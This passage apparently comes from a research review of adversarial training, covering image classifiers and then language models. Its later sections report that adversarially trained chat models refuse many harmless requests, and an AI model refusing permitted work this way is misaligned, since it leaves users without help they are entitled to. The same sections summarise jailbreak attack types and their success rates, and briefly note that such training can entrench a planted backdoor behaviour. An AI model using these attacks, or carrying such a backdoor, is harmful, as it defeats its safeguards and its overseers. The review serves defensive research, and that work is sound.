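The two networks in each pair perform about equally on ImageNetV2. The adversarially trained ones do slightly worse on ObjectNet and much better on all three sets of drawings and stylized images. Part of that lead may come from architecture, since the adversarially trained network has the newer design in both pairs. The first table, which compares networks of the same design, still shows gains on renditions.

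The steep falls on ImageNet-A come from lower ImageNet accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra point on ImageNet brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. A network that loses a few points of ImageNet accuracy to adversarial training can therefore lose twenty or more on ImageNet-A without being less robust than its ImageNet accuracy predicts.

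Adversarial training did beat the trend on renditions. A network with denoising layers and PGD training had an effective robustness of +22.7 points, the highest of any network without extra data, and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. AdvProp, which uses much milder attacks, had an effective robustness of +7.5 points but the highest accuracy without extra data, at 57.8%.

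### The budget matters here too

Networks with budgets tuned for corruptions gain almost nothing on renditions. Kireev and colleagues tested their ImageNet-100 networks on the classes that this set shares with ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, and on a stylized version of all 100 classes (accuracy in %):

| Training | Clean | ImageNet-R | Stylized | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.6 | 33.2 | 16.6 | 5.9 |
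| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 86.5 | 33.2 | 18.1 | 5.0 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.3 | 33.2 | 17.7 | 5.5 |
| RLAT | 86.5 | 33.1 | 17.7 | 6.3 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual training | 71.5 | 34.6 | 17.7 | 5.4 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 86.6 | 35.1 | 62.5 | 6.5 |
| Stylized ImageNet and RLAT | 86.5 | 37.0 | 63.4 | 6.5 |

Adversarial training with such small budgets probably does little to reduce a network's reliance on texture, and it hardly changes clean accuracy. The perceptual network, which had a much larger budget, gained 1.4 points on renditions although it was 15 points less accurate on clean images. It was also a larger network, so the budget may not be the only cause.

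Training on stylized photographs worked better on renditions than any of the adversarial methods alone, and combining it with RLAT gained another 1.9 points. The jump to 62.5% on stylized test images is unsurprising because the network had trained on images of the same kind. Kireev and colleagues concluded that no method was best on every type of change and that most gains were small.

A larger training budget can also reduce the gain on renditions. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, an ordinary ResNet-152 scored 40.5% on ImageNet-R, one adversarially trained at 4/255 scored 47.2%, and one with denoising layers and a larger budget scored 43.5%. On sketches, the network trained at 4/255 was two points better than the ordinary one, and the network with the larger budget was four points worse. The denoising layers could account for some of the difference between the two adversarially trained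 networks.

### Do these networks rely more on backgrounds?

ObjectNet removes the usual link between an object and its surroundings, so a network that identifies a hammer partly by the workbench will do badly on it. Moayeri and colleagues' theory of spurious features predicts that adversarial training with ℓ2 attacks makes networks rely more on surroundings. They tested this on five datasets with 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 for each of five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

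They divided each network's accuracy on ObjectNet by its clean accuracy. This ratio was lower for adversarially trained networks, while the same ratio for ImageNet-C stayed roughly constant. They took this as evidence that adversarial training does extra harm only when a change breaks the link between object and background. However, their ImageNet-C test left out the weather corruptions, including fog, the corruption on which adversarial training usually does the most harm.

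The ratio controls poorly for clean accuracy, because on ObjectNet it is also lower for less accurate ordinary networks. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, it is 0.26 for the ordinary ResNet-152 and 0.19 for the ordinary VGG-19. The adversarially trained ResNet-152, which is as accurate as VGG-19 on clean images, has a ratio of 0.18.

Tests that change the background directly are more convincing. ImageNet-9 sorts ImageNet objects into nine broad classes, and its objects can be cut out and pasted onto other pictures' backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues measured how much accuracy dropped when the new background came from a random class instead of the object's own class. The drop was larger than in the ordinary network for nine of the ten ℓ2 networks, but for only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks. For the ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its starting value, compared with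 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

The Waterbirds task is to tell land birds from water birds. In 95% of the training pictures, the bird appears on its usual background, and in the rest on the wrong one. The researchers kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new final layer on these pictures. They then measured the gap between accuracy on usual backgrounds and accuracy on wrong ones. The gap was larger than the ordinary network's for all ten ℓ2 networks and for six of the ten ℓ∞ networks. On both tests, it grew almost steadily with the budget.

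The remaining two datasets, RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M, mark which part of each picture belongs to the object or otherwise determines the label. Adding noise to one part at a time shows which part the network relies on. As the ℓ2 budget grew, networks became relatively less sensitive to noise on the object on both datasets. ℓ∞ training had this effect on RIVAL10, which has ten classes, but not on Salient ImageNet-1M, which has 1,000. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that with 1,000 classes, a small change is enough to make a background look typical of another class, so backgrounds offer less protection from an ℓ∞ attacker.

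There is therefore good evidence that ℓ2 training increases reliance on backgrounds. Tests on five more architectures with an ℓ2 budget of 3 gave the same result as tests on ResNets. The evidence for ℓ∞ training is mixed. Liu and colleagues trained their own networks with ℓ∞ attacks, so reliance on backgrounds may explain little of the accuracy those networks lost on ObjectNet.

Another experiment supports the idea that a useful background can protect a network from attacks. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green so that the tint correlated with the class, then trained ResNet-18s on them without adversarial training. Networks trained with more reliable tints were more accurate under attack on images with the same tints, and this gain was up to four times the gain on clean images. An attacker limited to small changes probably can't undo a tint that raises one colour channel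 by a quarter of its range.

### Newer results with CLIP

In 2025 results, adversarial training again lowered accuracy on photographs but did not always raise it on renditions. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of CLIP, which can label an image without training on the labels by finding the class name that fits it best. Two earlier methods briefly fine-tune OpenAI's CLIP on attacked ImageNet photographs, TeCoA with the class labels and FARE without them. The new model, ΔCLIP, was trained on attacked images from the start, using more than a billion web pictures. The table gives accuracy in % on images without attacks.

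| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 75.5 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 68.9 | 87.8 | 59.6 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.1 | 70.5 | 32.5 | 47.6 | 80.1 | 58.4 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.5 | 67.3 | 40.6 | 53.4 | 85.5 | 59.7 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 74.9 | 64.1 | 19.8 | 39.6 | 74.4 | 54.2 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.8 | 62.2 | 23.7 | 43.9 | 80.2 | 56.7 |
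| OpenAI CLIP, larger images | 76.6 | 70.9 | 77.5 | 71.7 | 89.1 | 61.0 |
| OpenCLIP | 72.8 | 65.4 | 46.5 | 59.9 | 84.9 | 59.6 |
| ΔCLIP, larger images | 74.8 | 66.7 | 46.1 | 63.3 | 91.3 | 68.3 |

Adversarial fine-tuning lowered CLIP's accuracy by 2 to 13 points on renditions and by 15 to 29 points on ObjectNet. Ordinary CLIP was already excellent on renditions, so relying less on texture and more on shape could improve it only a little. Fine-tuning on ImageNet photographs may cause some of the loss even without attacks, but the table doesn't include a CLIP model fine-tuned that way, so it isn't clear how much. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting to a small dataset.

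ΔCLIP's results are closer to the pattern in Liu and colleagues' benchmark. It does better than the OpenAI model that takes images of the same size on renditions and sketches, but worse on all four sets of photographs. Under an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255, its accuracy on renditions is 81.5%, while the OpenAI model's is zero.

But ΔCLIP is a larger network with different training data, and there is no matching model trained without attacks to compare it with. Training data alone can change these scores a lot. On ImageNet-A, OpenCLIP, which was trained on a different web collection without attacks, scores 24 points below OpenAI's CLIP of the same size and about the same as ΔCLIP.

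## Does adversarial training of language models help on unfamiliar text?

Adversarial training improved earlier language models, which classified text or picked answers out of a passage, by roughly one to four points on unfamiliar text. In chat models, it blocks several kinds of attack that were absent from training, but other kinds still succeed, and the models refuse more harmless requests. The main studies did not test typos or dialect, which are the closest equivalents of noise and fog in images.

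### Altering text instead of pixels

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An image adversary can raise a pixel value by one step out of 255, but a token has no slightly different version. Replacing a word can also change the correct answer. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, point out that nobody knows how to swap words automatically without that risk, because a word's meaning depends on its context. Searching for an attack is also hard, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different 20-token endings to a prompt.

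Researchers have three ways around this:

- They alter embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model looks up for each token. PGD then works much as it does on pixels.
- They alter hidden states, the activations in a later layer, much as the RLAT method does for images.
- They train on real prompts that a search algorithm, another model or a person has written to fool the model.

For a prompt of n tokens, the perturbation set for an embedding attack is usually a small ball around each token's embedding:

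$$\mathcal{S} = \left\{(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n) : \|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon \text{ for every token } i\right\}$$

Adversarial training can perturb a language model's embeddings instead of its text, leaving the rest of the min-max objective the same. Zhu and colleagues call this adversary strictly stronger than one that edits text, since it can produce inputs that no text produces. That is true only if the perturbation budget, ε, is large enough to include real word changes. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) sets ε between 0.05 and 0.1 of the average embedding length. If two unrelated tokens have embeddings of average length at a right angle to each other, swapping one for the other moves the input by 1.41 times that length, or 14 to 28 times the budget. As with natural corruptions, any benefit on real text therefore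 has to extend well beyond the changes used in training.

### Text classifiers

FreeLB alters the embeddings in several gradient steps and trains on the average loss over the altered versions. It raised BERT-base's score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and the larger RoBERTa model's from 88.5 to 88.8. In vision, by contrast, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary test data.

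Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, used a penalty instead. With f for the model's predicted probabilities and D for a measure of the difference between two predictions, they minimize

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda \max_{\|\tilde{x}-x\|\le\varepsilon} D\left(f(\tilde{x}),\,f(x)\right)$$

where x is the list of embeddings. The penalty asks for steady predictions, whether or not they are correct. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, applied a similar penalty during pretraining and called the method ALUM. Because adversarial steps take longer, they also gave an ordinary BERT-base extra pretraining that took about the same time. The scores are in %:

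| Test | Ordinary | Ordinary, longer training | ALUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, familiar kinds of source | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| MNLI, new kinds of source | 84.4 | 84.8 | 86.1 |
| SQuAD | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| SQuAD with a distracting sentence | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| ANLI | 47.4 | 47.8 | 50.1 |
| HellaSwag | 39.5 | 40.3 | 44.0 |

In MNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In SQuAD, it answers questions about a passage, and the harder version adds a sentence that appears to contain the answer. ANLI contains sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible ending to a passage.

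ALUM scored 0.8 points higher than the longer-trained model on MNLI text from familiar sources and 1.3 points higher on text from new ones. It scored about four points higher on SQuAD with distracting sentences, though those sentences still lowered its score by 30 points. ALUM also scored 0.8 to 2.3 points higher than ordinary BERT at picking out names in biomedical text, which is very different from the Wikipedia articles used for pretraining. That comparison did not include the longer-trained model.

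The largest reported gains are less reliable. On ANLI, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.0% with ALUM and 57.1% with SMART, but the baseline came from another team. That team's BERT-large scored 44.2%, below the 47.4% that Liu, Cheng and colleagues got with the smaller BERT-base, so the other team's training recipe was probably weaker. The fine-tuning data also included ANLI examples, so the test was not entirely unfamiliar.

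SMART's accuracy gains do not always come mainly from its adversarial penalty. The method also limits how far each update can move the model's predictions. On MNLI, removing the adversarial penalty eliminated 0.8 points of SMART's 1.1-point gain. But on RTE, a similar task with only about 2,500 training examples, SMART raised accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2%, and the version without the penalty reached 70.8%.

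SMART and ALUM used a budget of 0.00001 for each number in the embedding, so they probably work mainly by smoothing the model's predictions. Small budgets also did best against image corruptions. Liu, Cheng and colleagues suggest that language models also avoid the usual loss of accuracy because pretraining uses unlabelled text and because altered embeddings may stay closer to realistic inputs than altered pixels do.

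None of the benchmarks in these three papers tests typos or dialect, though Yonatan Belinkov and Yonatan Bisk had already tested translation systems on sentences with synthetic or natural noise in every word. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a paper from a contest on logical reasoning, describes adding FreeLB to make a model steadier under grammatical noise. The model's ranking score was 57.53, the same as with a penalty for inconsistent predictions, which needs less computation, so the team dropped FreeLB when it moved to a larger model. The ranking score doesn't measure accuracy on noisy text separately, so the result is weak evidence either way.

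### Training chat models to refuse

A text classifier should give the same answer when someone changes the wording slightly. Adversarial training of chat models usually aims instead to stop the model from giving a harmful answer, whatever the prompt. A prompt that gets around the model's refusals is called a jailbreak. Resistance to jailbreaks corresponds to adversarial accuracy on images, not to corruption accuracy.

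Xhonneux and colleagues' objective has three parts. Let x be a harmful request, y a refusal and ŷ a harmful answer, and let x_u and y_u be an ordinary request and its answer. They minimize the average of

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta) \;+\; \log p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

Here δ is the change to the embeddings that makes ŷ most likely, found with ten gradient steps. The first term rewards refusing under attack, the second penalizes the harmful answer, and the third rewards ordinary helpfulness. Without the third term, a model could do very well by refusing everything. They also tried a version that compares the model with its original version and needs no ordinary conversations.

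R2D2, an earlier method, trains the model on requests with real text added to the end by a search algorithm. Each attack takes 2,565 forward passes through the model and five backward passes, compared with ten of each for an embedding attack. One weight update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with embedding attacks.

Latent adversarial training attacks a model's hidden states. Casper, Schulze and colleagues used it in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), hoping to fix failures that nobody had yet found a prompt to trigger. Their adversary raises the loss, while the one in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) pushes the model towards a specific harmful answer.

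Casper and colleagues used deceptive human-written examples to test a classifier that flags descriptions of injuries. They trained it several times with different budgets and plotted its accuracy on ordinary text against its accuracy on the deceptive examples. Training against hidden-state attacks improved the area under the best trade-off curve by only 1.1% more than training against embedding attacks did. The study did not test jailbreaks. Adversarial training can also leave a planted behaviour in place when its trigger lies outside the training prompts. Casper and colleagues found settings in which the training entrenched such a behaviour, as Evan Hubinger and colleagues had found in another model.

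### Attacks absent from training

The fullest comparison is in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026), which tested several methods on 100 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each attack got a harmful answer from Llama3-8B, an open chat model with 8 billion weights. Lower is better.

| Training | Optimized ending | Rewriting by another model | Random variations | Generated prompts | Any attack |
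|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Embedding attacks | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Hidden-state attacks | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 |
| Embedding attacks and real prompts (MixAT) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Generated prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| Generated prompts and embedding attacks | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

The generated prompts come from a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a document. Given a harmful answer, the model writes a prompt that might plausibly have led to that answer. The last column also counts repeated attempts with the original request.

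Protection extends to some new attack types. Training on embedding attacks, without any adversarial wording, cut the success rate of optimized endings from 39% of requests to 4% and stopped random variations from working. Fine-tuning without attacks brought no such gain in Xhonneux and colleagues' tests. But generated prompts still succeeded on 88% of requests after embedding-attack training, and on 77% after *MixAT* (2025), which adds real adversarial prompts to the embedding attacks.

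Hu and colleagues' own method, in the last row, combines generated prompts with embedding attacks. Its low rates in the other columns are evidence of transfer, but its 32% on generated prompts is not, because the model trained on prompts from the same kind of generator, though for different requests. Training on generated prompts alone left the model vulnerable to random variations, so each half of the method protects against attacks that the other misses. On Qwen2.5-14B, another open model, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests after the combined training, compared with 93% after training on embedding attacks and 75% after MixAT.

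Hu and colleagues explain the gap by separating two tasks. An attack algorithm finds the worst change near each training prompt, but it does nothing about prompts far from all of them. They prove that a good generator can help with the distant prompts. Suppose the worst-case loss never exceeds M in size, and the generator's prompts differ from real ones by an average total variation distance of η, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Then

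$$\left|\text{average loss on real prompts} - \text{average loss on generated prompts}\right| \le 2M\eta$$

If η is 0.25, the two averages can still differ by half of M. Nobody can measure η directly because the true distribution of prompts that lead to harmful answers is unknown.

The experiments better support the idea that coverage matters. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of generated prompts per harmful request from 1 to 16, the success rate of generated attacks fell from 54% to 22%. The choice of prompts also mattered. The model resisted 78% of these attacks with the 16 most effective of 1,000 generated prompts for each request, compared with 39% with the 16 least effective. Similarly, varied augmentation improved robustness to image corruptions more than a stronger adversary did.

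Other work finds similar partial transfer:

- In Xhonneux and colleagues' tests, rewriting by another model succeeded on 10% of requests after training on embedding attacks and on 40% after R2D2, both using versions of Zephyr-7B. It still often worked on two other models, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B.
- *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Fu and colleagues that training on added endings of one length protects against endings whose length grows with its square.
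- *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves, for simplified transformers, that a larger embedding budget in training lowers a bound on the error when an attacker changes the actual text.
- *CHASE* (2026) reports that training against attacks found by reinforcement learning, without fixed templates, protects against other attack types. It says that earlier work on embedding attacks tested only the same kind of attack, but Xhonneux and colleagues had tested several text attacks.

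Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under optimized endings. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that they tested only about four models, all variants of one small model. The results on generated prompts show that such a close match on one attack type is weak evidence of a match on others.

Ordinary rewording is the closest thing to a natural corruption among jailbreaks. Hu and colleagues note that a model may refuse a carefully optimized attack but comply after a change of tense or a translation, neither of which depends on the model's gradient. Their main tests do not include these changes, so the table does not show whether better coverage fixes such failures.

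### Ordinary ability

Adversarial training has little effect on multiple-choice tests of knowledge. MMLU covers many school and university subjects. XSTest measures how often a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous. Hu and colleagues' results for both are in %, and higher is better:

| Training | Llama3-8B, MMLU | Llama3-8B, XSTest | Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU | Qwen2.5-14B, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
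| Original model | 63.8 | 66.0 | 78.9 | 74.8 |
| Embedding attacks | 63.7 | 46.4 | 78.7 | 54.4 |
| Hidden-state attacks | 61.9 | 44.4 | – | – |
| MixAT | 61.2 | 45.6 | 77.8 | 38.8 |
| Generated prompts and embedding attacks | 63.9 | 46.4 | 77.3 | 46.4 |

No method lowers MMLU scores by more than 2.6 points, but this probably understates the damage. Xhonneux and colleagues warn that researchers usually run MMLU without the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, so a model that refuses nearly everything in a conversation can still score well. ARC, another common test, compares the probabilities of given answers, so the model cannot refuse.

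Results were very different on a test that asks for worked answers. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that Llama 3 scored 45.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after latent adversarial training. The model scored 73.7% when trained with the paper's own method, which uses personality traits instead of harmful examples. The paper says this method fully preserves ordinary ability, so 73.7% is roughly what the original model would score. The loss of about 28 points could reflect weaker reasoning, more refusals or a harsher training setup than Hu and colleagues used.

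The training budget matters here as it does for images. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of the 2-billion-weight Gemma model with different settings. Larger budgets made the models more resistant to attacks but lowered their MMLU scores, and at the extreme a model became robust but useless.

### Refusing harmless requests

Adversarial training lowers scores much more on XSTest than on MMLU. Every adversarially trained model in Hu and colleagues' table answers 20 to 36 percentage points fewer of XSTest's harmless requests than the original model did. Llama3-8B still answered 67.2% of them after training with circuit breakers, a related method that redirects a model's internal states when they become harmful. But that training data included XSTest, so the score has the same problem as a corruption score from a network trained on the test corruptions. With different training settings,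 Hu and colleagues' own method came close to the original model's rate of answering, but it then resisted generated prompts only about as well as the earlier methods did.

On OR-Bench-Hard, another set of harmless prompts that look harmful, *Latent Personality Alignment* reports refusal rates of 99.6% for latent adversarial training and 97.3% for its own method. Both models refuse nearly all of these prompts, though the paper describes its method's lower rate as better calibration.

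Some of these refusals depend on grammar. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the harmful requests in common training sets are mostly commands, such as those beginning with "Tell me". The R2D2 model had learned to rely on this spurious feature. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered a polite request for a story, and it also answered harmful requests that were phrased politely. The models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained also relied on phrasing, but refused far fewer of the 40 harmless commands the researchers wrote as a test.

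This is a case of poor performance on an unfamiliar format, and standard benchmarks can miss it. R2D2 seemed useful on MT-Bench, which uses the chat template, because MT-Bench's questions are phrased differently from the harmful training requests.

*CHASE* reports a similar pattern with subject matter. Its model's over-refusals mostly involve fiction, role-play and games, settings that jailbreaks also often use. Training against more varied attacks can therefore move the unwanted refusals to a new kind of harmless request instead of removing them.

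Typos and dialect could cause the same problem, because a chat model can misunderstand a misspelled question or refuse to answer it. A direct test would ask a model the same ordinary questions before and after adversarial training, in standard English, with typos, in dialect and in unusual formats, and count wrong answers and refusals separately. The attack success rates, multiple-choice scores and refusal rates above are not substitutes for that test.
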